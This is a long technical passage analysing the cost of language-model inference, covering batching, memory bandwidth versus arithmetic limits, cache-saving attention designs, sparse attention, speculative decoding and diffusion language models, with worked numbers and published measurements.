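Decode can be compute-bound when contexts are short. For Llama 3 8B on an H100, each extra sequence adds about 16 microseconds of arithmetic for the weights and 0.04 microseconds of cache reading per token of context. These times are equal at about 420 tokens of context, and a large enough batch makes the whole step compute-bound only when the context is shorter than that. The same calculation for Llama 3 70B gives about 1,500 tokens, because the larger model has nearly nine times as many weights but only 2.5 times as much cache per token. Samples that share a prompt can also share its cache, which changes the threshold by an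 amount calculated in a later section.

In *We Bought the Whole GPU*, Spector, Juravsky and colleagues tested something close to the best case. They ran a 70-billion-weight Llama on eight H100s, with seven-word prompts and 30-token answers. The system generated 18,676 tokens per second at a batch of 1,024 and 31,516 at 8,192. At two FLOPs per weight per token, that is about 33% and 56% of the chips' combined 16-bit peak. Even then, attention was memory-bound, and much of their effort went into software that ran it at the same time as the compute-bound matrix multiplications. Few real workloads have such short prompts and answers, and at the larger batch each answer was generated at about four tokens per second.

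### Shorter numbers

Storing both weights and cache in 8 bits halves every byte count in the worked example. The H100 then holds 134 sequences and still reads 80 GB per step, so a step still takes 24 ms. Throughput slightly more than doubles, to about 5,600 tokens per second, because the smaller weights also free space for more sequences. The arithmetic units are now 12% busy if the chip computes in 16 bits. Computing in 8 bits as well doubles the chip's peak arithmetic rate, which brings them back to about 6%.

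Compressing only the weights is easier but helps much less at this context length. With 4-bit weights and a 16-bit cache, 70 sequences fit in memory and throughput rises by 19%.

The savings also depend on software. On the L4, Chen tried three packages that run Qwen-2.5-7B with weights of about 4 bits. A step took 62.3 ms with 16-bit weights, and the smaller weights could in theory have cut that to about 13 ms. The packages took 59.4, 45.2 and 17.4 ms. Chen explains that the slowest converts the weights back to 16 bits before multiplying, while the fastest has multiplication routines written for that generation of chip.

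### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which some layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. This saves arithmetic but makes weight reads harder to share between sequences, because two sequences may use different experts, whereas in a dense model, one without experts, they always use the same weights.

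Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, has 128 experts per layer and uses eight of them for each token. A single sequence reads a sixteenth of the expert weights and uses each once, so the intensity at 16 bits is 1. With 16 sequences, the router makes 128 choices. If these were independent and evenly spread, they would include about 82 different experts, and the chip would read about ten times as many bytes for sixteen times the arithmetic. The intensity would be about 1.6, compared with 16 for a dense model.

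Once the batch is large enough to use every expert at each step, the intensity is the batch size divided by 16. Keeping an H100 busy on the expert layers would take about 4,700 sequences instead of 295. If each sequence had 8,192 tokens of context, their caches would need 3.8 terabytes, the entire memory of 48 H100s.

Measurements by Siavashi and colleagues are consistent with this. The expert layers took about 36% of decode time at batch sizes of both 1 and 32. At the larger batch size, the mixture-of-experts model took 0.96 ms per token, almost the same as the 0.98 ms for Qwen3-32B, a dense model that uses about ten times as many weights per token. The comparison somewhat favors the dense model, because the mixture-of-experts model had four times as much context to reread.

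Large providers can gather big batches by pooling many users' requests on a rack of connected chips. *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), from a personal blog, estimates the economical batch at about 2,000 sequences per rack. However, Ma and Patterson note that spreading experts over many chips increases communication between the chips.

### Latency and memory capacity

Every sequence in a batch waits for the whole step to finish before it gets its next token. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) shows that for a dense model with short contexts, where the cache hardly matters, the best batch size is the break-even number from earlier, 295 for an H100 at 16 bits. Up to that size, extra sequences add no time, because the chip needs that time to read the weights anyway. Beyond it, every sequence waits longer and the cost per token doesn't fall.

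With long contexts, any increase in batch size makes each answer slower. In the worked example, going from one sequence to 59 makes each token almost 13 times cheaper and each answer 4.6 times slower. Going from 32 to 59 sequences is a poor trade, because it adds 17% to throughput but makes each step 57% longer. Recasens and colleagues measured a much steeper tradeoff on OPT-1.3B. A batch of 96 gave 83% of the maximum throughput with 13.8 ms between tokens, compared with 73.8 ms when they didn't limit the batch.

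Chat services have to stop somewhere on this curve, but a bulk job can keep trading latency for throughput until the memory is full. After that, waiting longer gains nothing, even for a job with no deadline. A step that reads everything in memory once takes capacity divided by bandwidth, which is 24 ms on an H100. The blog puts this time at around 20 ms across many generations of HBM, and the chips in the previous section's table range from 15 ms (Rubin) to 39 ms (the 80 GB A100).

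Long contexts fill the memory quickly. At 32,768 tokens, the H100 in the example would hold 14 sequences instead of 59. The serving chapter of *How To Scale Your Model* calculates that 240 sequences of that length need 1.3 TB of 8-bit cache for Llama 3 70B, while the weights take 70 GB.

### Links between chips

Splitting a model across several chips pools their memory and bandwidth, and each chip reads only its share of the weights. But the chips then have to combine their partial results several times in every layer, and each exchange takes time. Erdil models this for short contexts as

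time per token = layers × exchanges per layer × time per exchange + (reading or arithmetic time on one chip, whichever is longer) ÷ number of chips

Erdil assumes four exchanges between chips per layer, each lasting about 2 microseconds × (√chips − 1). For Llama 3 70B on H100s at 16 bits, reading the 140 GB of weights would take one chip 42 ms if they fitted in its memory. Sampling is fastest with about 26 chips, which spend 1.6 ms per token reading weights and 2.6 ms exchanging results, producing about 240 tokens per second. With 64 chips, a token takes 5.1 ms instead of 4.2 ms, because the added exchange time exceeds the time saved on reading. Doubling every chip's memory bandwidth would cut the best time only to 3.2 ms, and faster arithmetic would not change it.

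At this speed, the 26 chips use about 2.6 times as much chip time per token as the weight reads alone would need. A bulk job is better run on fewer chips with a bigger batch, and then the amount of data sent over the links matters more than the delay of each message. To reduce that data on their eight H100s, Spector and colleagues kept a full copy of one set of weight matrices on every chip. This cut the traffic after attention to an eighth, but it took 9 GB more memory per chip and reduced the largest possible batch by about 15%.

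## Attention designs that read less from memory

Batching leaves attention memory-bound, but changing the attention design can help by making the chip read fewer bytes per token or use each byte more often. Model designers have done both, and the smallest caches now store less than a hundredth as many bytes per token as Llama 3 8B's.

### How often the chip uses each cached number

At 16 bits, the arithmetic intensity of attention equals the number of times the chip uses each cached number. Several query heads can share one cached head, and one stored vector can serve as both key and value. Zadouri and colleagues put these two kinds of reuse into one formula:

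arithmetic intensity ≈ 2 × query heads per cached head ÷ m

Here m is 1 if one stored vector serves as both key and value, and 2 if the model stores them separately. The formula holds when the context has many more tokens than there are query heads.

In multi-head attention, the original design, every query head has its own keys and values, so the chip uses each number it reads from the cache once. Multi-query attention (2019) shares one key-value head among all the query heads. With 32 query heads, the cache shrinks 32-fold and the intensity rises to 32, but the model usually gets somewhat worse. Grouped-query attention (2023), used in Llama 3, is a compromise in which small groups of query heads share a key-value head.

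DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced multi-head latent attention in 2024. It caches one short vector per token, called the latent, from which the model could rebuild every head's key and value. Rebuilding them at every step would take a lot of arithmetic, but the chip can avoid it. If a key is a matrix W times the latent c, then comparing a query q with that key gives

q · (W c) = (Wᵀ q) · c

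so the chip transforms the query once and compares it directly with all the stored latents. It treats values the same way, adding up latents first and transforming only the sum. Every query head therefore uses each latent twice, once as a key and once as a value. A few extra cached numbers record the token's position.

Zadouri and colleagues propose two more designs. Grouped-tied attention keeps the groups of grouped-query attention but stores only a value for each group. Half of the value also serves as half of the key. The other half of the key, which carries the position, is one small vector that all groups share. Grouped latent attention splits DeepSeek's latent into smaller ones, two in the main experiments, and gives each its own group of query heads.

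The next table applies all six designs to the earlier worked example, an H100 filled with sequences of 8,192 tokens, as if Meta had trained Llama 3 8B with each one. The throughputs are upper limits.

| Design | Cache per token in each layer | Intensity | Sequences that fit | Tokens/s | Arithmetic busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 16,384 bytes | 1 | 14 | 620 | 1% |
| Grouped-query, 8 cached heads | 4,096 bytes | 4 | 59 | 2,490 | 5% |
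| Grouped-tied, 8 cached heads | 2,176 bytes | 8 | 112 | 4,690 | 10% |
| Grouped latent, 2 latents | 1,152 bytes | 32 | 211 | 8,860 | 23% |
| Multi-head latent | 1,152 bytes | 64 | 211 | 8,860 | 31% |
| Multi-query | 512 bytes | 32 | 476 | 19,950 | 41% |

Multi-query attention has half the intensity of multi-head latent attention but more than twice its throughput. Part of latent attention's high intensity comes from extra arithmetic, because each query head works on a latent of 512 numbers instead of a key of 128. This arithmetic doesn't slow sampling while memory is the limit, but it is useful only if it improves the model.

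### What sharing does to quality

To test that, Zadouri and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 183 million to 1.47 billion weights, on web text. They used 25 billion tokens for the smallest and 50 billion for the others. They then compared perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

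| Design | 183M weights | 434M | 877M | 1.47B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 16.72 | 12.98 | 11.50 | 10.31 |
| Multi-query | 16.97 | 13.07 | 11.41 | – |
| Grouped-query, 4 cached heads | 16.58 | 12.85 | 11.34 | 10.20 |
| Grouped-tied, 4 cached heads | 16.61 | 12.79 | 11.23 | 10.13 |
| Grouped latent, 2 latents | 16.37 | 12.46 | 11.29 | 10.22 |
| Multi-head latent | 16.32 | 12.56 | 11.36 | 10.26 |

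Multi-head attention has the largest cache but never scores best. Sharing keys and values removes weights from the attention layers, and Zadouri and colleagues compensated by widening the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. When they did not widen those layers in the smallest model, grouped-query attention scored 17.07 and multi-query 17.39, both worse than multi-head attention's 16.71. Latent attention still did better than multi-head, at 16.40.

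The 1.47-billion-weight models also scored within about a point of each other on seven standard tests, from 59.1% for multi-head latent attention to 60.2% for the grouped-query and grouped-tied designs. These gaps are too small to rank the designs with any confidence, and production models are hundreds of times larger. Still, the results suggest that a model can give up most of its cache with little loss in test scores. The 1.47-billion-weight grouped-tied model stores 1,152 bytes per token in each layer, compared with 8,192 for the multi-head model.

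Adding query heads could be another way to use spare arithmetic, since it doesn't enlarge the cache. In the 434-million-weight grouped-query model, Zadouri and colleagues tripled the query heads from 16 to 48 and shrank other attention matrices to make up for the added weights. This tripled the arithmetic per cached byte but didn't improve the model, and perplexity rose slightly from 12.85 to 12.92. (The paper's main table lists 12.92 for the ordinary model, apparently by mistake.)

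### Splitting the cache over several chips

The usual way to divide attention over several chips is to give each chip some of the query heads. Each chip then needs only the cached heads that serve its query heads. If there are fewer cached heads than chips, some chips have to hold copies of the same head, and with a single cached head every chip holds the whole cache.

The table gives the cache that each chip has to store and read per token in each layer, for the same Llama-shaped model.

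| Design | 1 chip | 2 chips | 4 chips | 8 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 16,384 bytes | 8,192 | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| Grouped-query, 8 cached heads | 4,096 bytes | 2,048 | 1,024 | 512 |
| Grouped-tied, 8 cached heads | 2,176 bytes | 1,152 | 640 | 384 |
| Grouped latent, 2 latents | 1,152 bytes | 640 | 640 | 640 |
| Multi-head latent | 1,152 bytes | 1,152 | 1,152 | 1,152 |
| Multi-query | 512 bytes | 512 | 512 | 512 |

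Multi-head latent attention reads little more than a quarter as much from memory as grouped-query attention on one chip, but more than twice as much on eight. With latent attention, each of the eight chips does an eighth of the arithmetic but still reads the entire cache, so the arithmetic done per byte read falls to an eighth of its one-chip value.

Zadouri and colleagues compared DeepSeek-Coder-V2's normal latent attention with a version whose latent they had split into eight parts, one per chip. They ran the model, a mixture-of-experts with 236 billion weights, on eight H100s with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 4,000. The split version had random weights in its attention layers, so the test measured only speed. With 16 requests at a time, the split version produced 561 tokens per second and the normal version 481. With 64 requests, the split version produced 1,461 and the normal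 version 859.

An operator with many requests can avoid most of the copying without changing the model. The eight chips can work as four pairs, each handling attention for different requests, while the feed-forward layers still run across all eight. At 128 requests, pairing raised the normal model's throughput from 859 to 2,122 tokens per second. The eight-part version split across all eight chips reached 1,363, and a latent split in two, with the chips also in pairs, reached 2,474. Pairing works less well with few requests or very uneven lengths, because some pairs finish early and wait. Bulk sampling rarely has too few requests, so copying matters less there than for chat.

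In a test of the attention software alone, with 128 query heads on an H100, multi-head latent attention reached 610 TFLOP/s, or 62% of the chip's peak. The grouped version, with two latents, reached only 360 TFLOP/s but ran about 20% faster than DeepSeek's software for the ungrouped version. When the model checked two tokens per pass, the grouped version ran more than twice as fast as the ungrouped one, which was then limited by the chip's arithmetic speed.

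### One set of weights, two ways to run it

Comparisons between attention designs usually confound speed with quality because each design needs its own trained model. *GQLA* (Meng and Pan, 2026) removes that problem with a variant of latent attention that can run in two ways with the same weights. The variant has 128 query heads in eight groups of 16, and the heads in each group share the matrices that turn a latent into a key and a value.

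The compact method caches only the latent, as DeepSeek does. It reads 1,152 bytes per cached token in each layer and does about 242 FLOPs per byte. The expanded method computes each group's key and value in advance and caches those, like ordinary grouped-query attention. It reads 5,120 bytes per cached token in each layer and does 16 FLOPs per byte. Both methods give the same outputs, apart from rounding.

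Meng and Pan ran both on two Nvidia chips with different compute-to-bandwidth ratios. The H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, has the same ratio as the H100, 295 FLOPs per byte. The H20-3e, an export-restricted chip, has 148 TFLOP/s of 16-bit arithmetic and 4.8 TB/s of bandwidth, a ratio of 31. The plain H20 has slower memory and a ratio of 37. The compact way's intensity is a little below the H800's ratio and almost eight times the H20-3e's.

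The next table gives their measurements for one attention layer, in thousands of tokens per second per chip, with 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens. They ran each chip's share of the work on a single chip, so the figures leave out communication between chips.

| Chip | Way of running | No split | 2 chips | 4 chips | 8 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | Compact | **261** | **306** | **310** | 313 |
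| H800 | Expanded | 75 | 148 | 291 | **558** |
| H20-3e | Compact | 47 | 94 | 95 | 95 |
| H20-3e | Expanded | **101** | **194** | **376** | **742** |

On an unsplit H800, the compact way is 3.5 times as fast as the expanded way. Its lead shrinks to 7% when the layer is split over four chips, and at eight the expanded way is 1.8 times as fast. This matches the ratio of bytes read almost exactly, since each of the eight chips reads 1,152 bytes per cached token in the compact way and 640 in the expanded way. On the H20-3e, the expanded way is faster at every degree of splitting. At eight chips, the H20-3e is faster than the H800 because it has faster memory, despite having less than a sixth of the H800's arithmetic speed.

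The expanded way's 7.8-fold lead on eight H20-3e chips overstates its advantage, because the software Meng and Pan used for the compact way reached only 95,000 tokens per second. The chips' memory bandwidth and arithmetic speed would allow about 500,000. Based on the hardware alone, the expanded way would be about 1.8 times as fast, as on the H800.

They also ran a complete model, a converted version of the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-V3.1, on eight H20-3e chips. With the same number of sequences in memory, the expanded way raised throughput by 22% to 35% for prompts between 8,000 and 64,000 tokens. At 16,000 tokens, it produced 193 tokens per second instead of 143. The smaller cache per chip also left room for 72 sequences instead of 40, which raised throughput to 215 tokens per second. These gains are smaller than those for attention alone because the rest of the model takes the same time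 either way. Some of the gain may come from the compact way's slow software. Meng and Pan didn't run the full model on H800s.

Converting DeepSeek's model reduced its quality in a way that the throughput figures don't show. Its average score on eight standard tests hardly moved, from 77.84% to 77.79%, but its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 3.21 to 6.05, a large decline in quality that multiple-choice tests could easily miss. Training with shared matrices from the start seems to reduce quality much less. In Meng and Pan's largest training run, the gap in training loss to ordinary latent attention was only 0.004, though those models had eight query heads per group instead of 16.

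### Which ratio favours which design

For each cached token in a layer, the compact way does about 279,000 FLOPs and reads 1,152 bytes, while the expanded way does 82,000 FLOPs and reads 5,120 bytes. On one chip, the compact way is slower only if its arithmetic takes longer than reading 5,120 bytes, which happens when the chip can do fewer than about 54 FLOPs in the time it takes to read a byte. The threshold is the same with two or four chips, though with four the compact way is at most 11% faster. With eight, the expanded way is faster whatever the ratio of FLOPs to bytes.

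The chips in the earlier table all have 16-bit ratios between 139 and 313, well above 54, so a moderate change in the ratio would not reverse this choice on them. Splitting attention over eight of the chips would reverse it.

The ratio decides how much arithmetic a design can usefully add. At 16 bits, DeepSeek's design is slightly memory-bound on an H800 but slightly compute-bound on Rubin, whose ratio is 208. If the same model stores its cache and computes in 8 bits, its intensity doubles to 484. Rubin's ratio at 8 bits is 911, so the design is memory-bound again and leaves nearly half of the chip's arithmetic unused. A design tuned to one chip and number format can therefore be badly matched to another, and adding more arithmetic per byte would keep helping only if the ratio kept rising.

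### Reading only part of the cache

All these designs still read the whole context at every step, while sparse attention skips most of it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes the version that several large open models now use. A small component called the indexer keeps its own short key for every earlier token. At each step it scores all these keys against the current token and picks the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, and attention reads only their cache entries.

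DeepSeek added this to an existing model. It first trained the indexer alone for 1,000 steps to pick the tokens that full attention weighted most, then trained the whole model for another 15,000 steps with the skipping switched on. The resulting model performed about as well as its predecessor in DeepSeek's tests and in rankings based on human votes, and scored four points higher on an outside test of long documents.

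With 131,072 tokens of context, the model's full latent cache is 151 MB per layer, and the selected entries are only 2.4 MB. But the chip also has to read the indexer's keys, which add 17 MB per layer if each key is 128 numbers of 8 bits, as in DeepSeek's next model. The chip then reads about 19 MB per layer, an eighth of the full cache. Longer contexts can't reduce this fraction below a ninth, because the keys grow with the context and are a ninth of the size of the latents.

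*AttentionIndex* (2026) measured how long selection takes for prompts of a million tokens. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scoring and selecting took 53% of prefill time, 2.4 times as long as the sparse attention itself. On GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, they took 58%, 5.2 times as long as the sparse attention. The paper proposes sorting the keys into groups in advance and scoring only the most promising groups.

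Other designs also speed up selection. *IndexCache* (2026) reuses one layer's selection in other layers, so fewer layers need to scan. *LiteTopK* (2026) merges scoring and selection into one operation, so the chip no longer writes all the scores out to HBM and reads them back. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) lets a layer start attention with the selection from an earlier scan while the next scan is still running. Its gains shrink when many short requests fill the batch and use up the memory bandwidth.

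Skipping entries also doesn't shrink the cache, since any entry might be needed at a later step. In the tests for *Multi-layer Indexer*, the cache limited a server to six requests at 128,000 tokens of context and two at 195,000. With batches that small, the time spent reading the weights is shared among only a few sequences.

### Shrinking the cache itself

DeepSeek's 2026 models therefore store less in the cache and also skip more of it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two kinds of layer that alternate through most of the model. One kind packs every four tokens into one cache entry, and its indexer picks 512 or 1,024 entries to read, depending on the model's size. The other packs every 128 tokens into one entry and reads every entry. Both kinds also read the last 128 tokens uncompressed, because recent tokens matter most.

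Each cache entry is a single 576-byte vector that serves as both key and value for all the query heads. Averaged over the two kinds of layer, the cache takes about 82 bytes per token in each layer. Ordinary grouped-query attention with eight cached heads takes 4,096 bytes, so this cache is 2% of the usual size, which matches the figure DeepSeek gives.

The saving in bytes read is even larger. With a million tokens of context, the larger V4 model's indexer reads about 16 MB in a selecting layer, and attention reads another 0.6 MB. A heavily packed layer reads 4.5 MB. The average layer reads around 10 MB, compared with 4.1 GB for grouped-query attention. The indexer's scan also does a lot of arithmetic per byte read, about 256 FLOPs in 4-bit arithmetic, though a Blackwell chip could do 1,250 per byte.

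DeepSeek estimates that with a million tokens of context, the larger V4 model needs 27% as many FLOPs per token as V3.2 and a cache 10% the size, although it uses more weights per token. These savings are calculated, and actual speedups depend on the software.

In September 2026, DeepSeek went further with the model it describes in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Only four of its 40 layers compute their own long-range cache, and most of the others reuse one of those four. Three of the four pack two tokens into each entry and the fourth keeps one entry per token, for a total of 2.5 entries per token. The model stores the entries in 4 bits, which DeepSeek found harmed quality only marginally. Each entry takes 356 bytes including the indexer's key, so the whole model stores 890 bytes per token, compared with 131,072 for Llama 3 8B, a far smaller model.

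The indexer also does less work, because most layers reuse an earlier layer's selection and four others choose from a shortlist of 16,384 entries instead of the whole context. Increasing the context from 4,000 to a million tokens raises the FLOPs per generated token by only a quarter.

At a million tokens, the V4.1-Flash cache takes up 890 MB per sequence, and the sum of the scans and selected entries suggests that the chips read roughly 180 MB of it per token. The model's 552 billion main weights would take up 276 GB even at 4 bits each, and a large batch uses nearly all of them at every step. Reading the weights once would then take as long as the cache reads for about 1,500 such sequences. In a model like this, most of the memory traffic comes from the weights again, and larger batches can spread the weight reads over more tokens.

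## Producing several tokens in one pass

Besides enlarging the batch, a chip can spread each read of the model's weights over several tokens of one answer, even though each token depends on the ones before it. Speculative decoding does this by guessing several tokens ahead and checking the guesses together, while diffusion language models draft a whole block of text at once and revise it. Both methods do some arithmetic whose results don't appear in the answer, so they add little to the cost of sampling only while the chip has unused arithmetic capacity.

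### Guessing and checking

Given guesses for the next k tokens, the main model processes the latest token and all k guesses in one pass, which gives its own probabilities for each of the next k + 1 positions. The software then checks the guesses in order, accepting each with probability min(1, p ÷ q), where p is the main model's probability for the token and q is the guesser's. At the first rejection, it draws a replacement from the main model's corrected probabilities and discards the later guesses. If it accepts every guess, it draws one extra token from the main model's probabilities for the last position.

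A pass therefore always yields at least one token, and the answers follow the same probabilities as ordinary decoding, apart from rounding. (Recurrent models make rejection harder, because they have already folded the guesses into their state.)

Say the main model accepts each guess with probability α, provided that it accepted the ones before. The first guess survives with probability α, the second with α², and so on. Adding the replacement or extra token gives

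expected tokens per pass = 1 + α + α² + … + α^k = (1 − α^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − α)

With four guesses and α at 0.8, that is 3.36 tokens per pass. More guesses add less and less, and no number of them gets past five tokens. If making one guess takes a fraction c of the time of a main-model pass, then

speedup = expected tokens per pass ÷ (1 + kc)

At c = 0.05, the 3.36 tokens become a speedup of 2.8.

The speedup depends on how long each guess takes as well as how often it is accepted. In *Speculative Decoding*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of guesser in vLLM on H100s. On grade-school maths problems, a one-billion-weight model guessed for Llama 3 70B with 75% of its tokens accepted, and each guess took about 12.5% of the time of a main-model pass. Three guesses then give 3.25 tokens in the time of 1.375 passes, a speedup of at most 2.4 times. For Qwen3-8B, a smaller main model,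 81% of guesses were accepted, but each took about 37.5% of the time of a pass, so the same calculation gives a speedup of at most 1.6 times.

Multi-token prediction avoids most of that overhead. The developer trains small extra layers together with the main model to guess the tokens after the next one. Liu and colleagues ran it on GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion weights, and measured acceptance rates of 0.92, 0.68 and 0.38 for the first, second and third guesses. At those rates, each pass would produce an average of 2.8 to 3.0 tokens, depending on whether each rate counts all passes or only those in which the earlier guesses were accepted. The measured speedup was 1.3 to 1.8 times. They suggest that the later guesses are poor because the public release includes only the layers for the first guess, which the software has to reuse for the others.

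The guesser that needs the least compute uses no model. It searches for the last few tokens earlier in the text and proposes whatever followed them there. This works badly on most text, but on code edits that repeat much of the prompt, its speedup was up to twice that of a trained guesser.

### What happens as the batch grows

The formula assumes that checking k + 1 tokens takes no longer than producing one, which is true only while the chip is waiting for memory. With short contexts, a batch that checks five tokens per sequence reaches the H100's break-even point of 295 vectors at 59 sequences, and every sequence beyond that lengthens the pass. The next table gives the resulting upper limits on the speedup, assuming that α is 0.8 and guessing takes no time.

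| Batch size | One guess | Four guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 59 | 1.8× | 3.4× |
| 100 | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| 198 | 1.3× | 1.0× |
| 295 or more | 0.9× | 0.7× |

Once ordinary decoding is compute-bound, guessing tokens ahead lowers throughput. One guess yields an average of 1.8 tokens for two tokens' worth of arithmetic, and four guesses yield 3.4 tokens for five tokens' worth.

Serving tests show the same pattern. Liu and colleagues measured EAGLE, a popular trained guesser, on Llama 3.1 8B, and its speedup fell from 1.73 at a batch size of one to 1.21 at 128. They also tried checking a branching tree of about 20 guesses instead of a chain of three. For Qwen3-8B on the maths problems, the tree raised the tokens per pass from 2.25 to 2.92 and the speedup at a batch size of one from 1.65 to 1.85. At a batch size of 64, the tree was slower than ordinary decoding on every task, while the chain was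 still faster. This follows from the rule above, since 64 sequences with about 21 tokens each make 1,344 vectors, 4.6 times what the chip can process during one read of the weights.

*AgentSpec* (2026) found an earlier reversal. With Qwen3-8B working as a coding agent, a newer version of EAGLE sped up decoding more than 2.5 times at a batch of one, but guessing was slower than ordinary decoding once the maximum batch exceeded 32. *JS²* (2026) measured the same decline on Nvidia's A100 and on the RTX 4090, a consumer card. The best number of guesses fell as batches grew, and at high enough load even a single guess slowed the system.

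Long contexts should delay the reversal, because a pass that checks several tokens reads each sequence's cache only once. In the earlier example of Llama 3 8B with 8,192 tokens of context, a full H100 spends 23.7 ms per step on reading. Checking five tokens for each of its 59 sequences would take only 6.1 ms of arithmetic, so the full 3.4-fold gain should still be available. By the same calculation, five-token checks stay memory-bound at any batch size once contexts exceed about 2,200 tokens. The results in *AgentSpec* suggest that real software gains much less, probably because it runs the checking pass far below the chip's limits and because guessing also takes time.

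Liu and colleagues found that the gain shrinks faster for the 70-billion-weight Llama than for the 8-billion one as the batch grows, and attribute this to running the larger model on four GPUs. That explanation seems doubtful, since four GPUs have four times the memory bandwidth as well as four times the arithmetic capacity. A likelier reason is that the larger model has more weights relative to its cache, so its arithmetic takes as long as its memory reads at a smaller batch size.

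A separate guessing model needs its own cache. For Qwen3-8B, this raised the cache per token from 144 to 256 kilobytes, so little more than half as many sequences fit in memory during bulk sampling. Liu and colleagues ran every test with random sampling switched off, but drawing many different answers to one prompt requires randomness, which may change how often the main model accepts a guess.

Operators of chat services can't simply choose a batch size at which guessing tokens ahead is worthwhile, because the scheduler in a program like vLLM sets the batch size based on current traffic (*An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving*, 2026). Operators of bulk jobs can choose, but they usually want the biggest batch that fits in memory.

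### How a diffusion model writes a block

Diffusion language models borrow a method from image generators, which start from random noise and clean it up over several passes. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent open diffusion language model in detail. Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma by retraining Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model that generates one token at a time, to produce text in blocks of 256 tokens.

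The chip first prefills the prompt into a KV cache, as usual. It then fills a block with 256 random tokens and runs the model on all of them at once. Every position can attend to the cache and to every other position in the block, including later ones. For each position, the model outputs a probability for every possible token.

The software then ranks the positions by entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about each one. It keeps the most certain predictions until their entropies add up to a small limit, and puts new random tokens in the other positions. The next pass starts from this partly cleaned block. Later passes can still change tokens that earlier ones kept.

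The passes stop when the model is confident on average and its top choices are the same in two consecutive passes, or after 48 passes. In Google DeepMind's tests, this took about 12 passes. One more pass writes the finished block into the KV cache before the model starts the next block. So about 13 passes produce 256 tokens, or about 19.7 tokens per pass.

Some earlier diffusion models reprocess the entire prompt and answer on every pass, without a cache. Their passes do far more arithmetic, and the amount rises steeply with the length of the text.

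### FLOPs and bytes per finished token

If a model needs P passes to produce a block of C tokens, each finished token takes P times the FLOPs of an ordinary decode step, because the model processes every position P times. Each pass reads the weights and the cache once for the whole block, so the number of bytes read per token falls by a factor of C ÷ P. With 13 passes and 256 tokens, the chip does 13 times as much arithmetic per token and reads about a twentieth as many bytes.

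The next table shows the results for Llama 3 8B and a hypothetical diffusion version of it, running on an H100 at 16 bits with 8,192 tokens of context. For speculative decoding, it assumes four guesses that take no time to generate and an acceptance rate of 0.8. All speeds are upper limits for the whole chip.

| Method | Sequences | Billion FLOPs per finished token | GB read per finished token | Tokens/s | Arithmetic busy |
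|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 1 | 20 | 17.1 | 196 | 0.4% |
| Speculative | 1 | 30 | 5.1 | 660 | 2% |
| Diffusion | 1 | 265 | 0.87 | 3,700 | 100% |
| Next-token | 59 | 20 | 1.35 | 2,490 | 5% |
| Speculative | 59 | 30 | 0.40 | 8,400 | 26% |
| Diffusion | 59 | 265 | 0.07 | 3,700 | 100% |

For a single answer, diffusion is 19 times as fast as next-token decoding, but it uses all of the chip's arithmetic capacity, leaving none for a second sequence. Under these assumptions, speculative decoding overtakes diffusion when the chip processes about nine sequences at once. Next-token decoding never quite catches up because it is limited by the time needed to read the caches.

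### Measurements of diffusion models

*Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (Kim, Hooper and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 8B with LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model of similar size and ability. On an RTX A6000, a workstation card that can do 202 16-bit FLOPs for each byte it reads from memory, LLaDA's passes became compute-bound once the text was longer than about 128 tokens. Dividing the answer into blocks and caching the rest made LLaDA two to three times faster, but it was still slower than Llama. The usual setting at the time was one pass per generated token, so LLaDA's extra arithmetic did not reduce the number of passes.

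They then varied the batch size on an A100, with 128-token answers and blocks of 32. With short prompts, Llama's throughput kept rising up to a batch of 16, while LLaDA's levelled off at a batch of about eight and at a much lower speed. *How Efficient Are Diffusion Language Models?* (2025) found a similar pattern for batches from 1 to 64. Throughput stayed flat for a diffusion model without blocks, levelled off for one with blocks, and kept rising for a next-token model.

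Cutting the number of passes without special training lowered LLaDA's accuracy. With 128-token answers, it solved 73.6% of grade-school maths problems using 128 passes per answer, 61.7% using 32 and 29.7% using 16. Special training can avoid much of this loss. *CDLM* (2025) trained models to work in fewer passes. They ran 1.1 to 4.2 times as fast as next-token models of equal size, but scored lower in three of four comparisons. For DiffusionGemma, Google DeepMind combined reinforcement learning with training for fewer passes, which raised output from 5 to nearly 20 tokens per pass and also improved scores.

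Fan and Skadron measured the chip more closely in *Hardware Characterization of Diffusion vs. Autoregressive Language Model Inference*. They ran Llama 3 8B, LLaDA-8B, Dream-7B (another diffusion model without blocks) and LLaDA2.1-mini (a mixture-of-experts model that works in blocks) on an H100 with 94 GB of memory. With 2,048 tokens of text, a pass over the full sequence did 400 to 500 FLOPs per byte and reached 300 to 370 TFLOP/s, while Llama's decode steps did 1 to 10 FLOPs per byte and reached about 10 TFLOP/s.

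Fan and Skadron conclude that full-sequence passes are compute-bound. That seems right, although 370 TFLOP/s is less than half of this chip's 835. Much of the remaining time goes to simple operations such as additions and normalization, which run on the general-purpose units and move a lot of data to and from memory.

One LLaDA pass took 108 ms, about seven times as long as one Llama decode step, so LLaDA has to finish more than seven tokens per pass to be faster than Llama on a single sequence. Increasing the batch from 1 to 16 raised throughput by only 8% for LLaDA and 16% for Dream, and both ran out of memory beyond 16. If Llama's step takes about as long with 16 sequences as with one, LLaDA would have to finish around 100 tokens per sequence in every pass to match Llama's throughput at a batch of 16.

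The block size determines where a model falls between the two extremes. Increasing LLaDA2.1-mini's block size from 1 token to 1,024 raised its use of the chip's arithmetic capacity from 7% to 30%. Fan and Skadron recommend choosing the block size partly to suit the chip, though larger blocks are harder to train well and, when a model runs on several GPUs, require more data to move between them.

### The latest models

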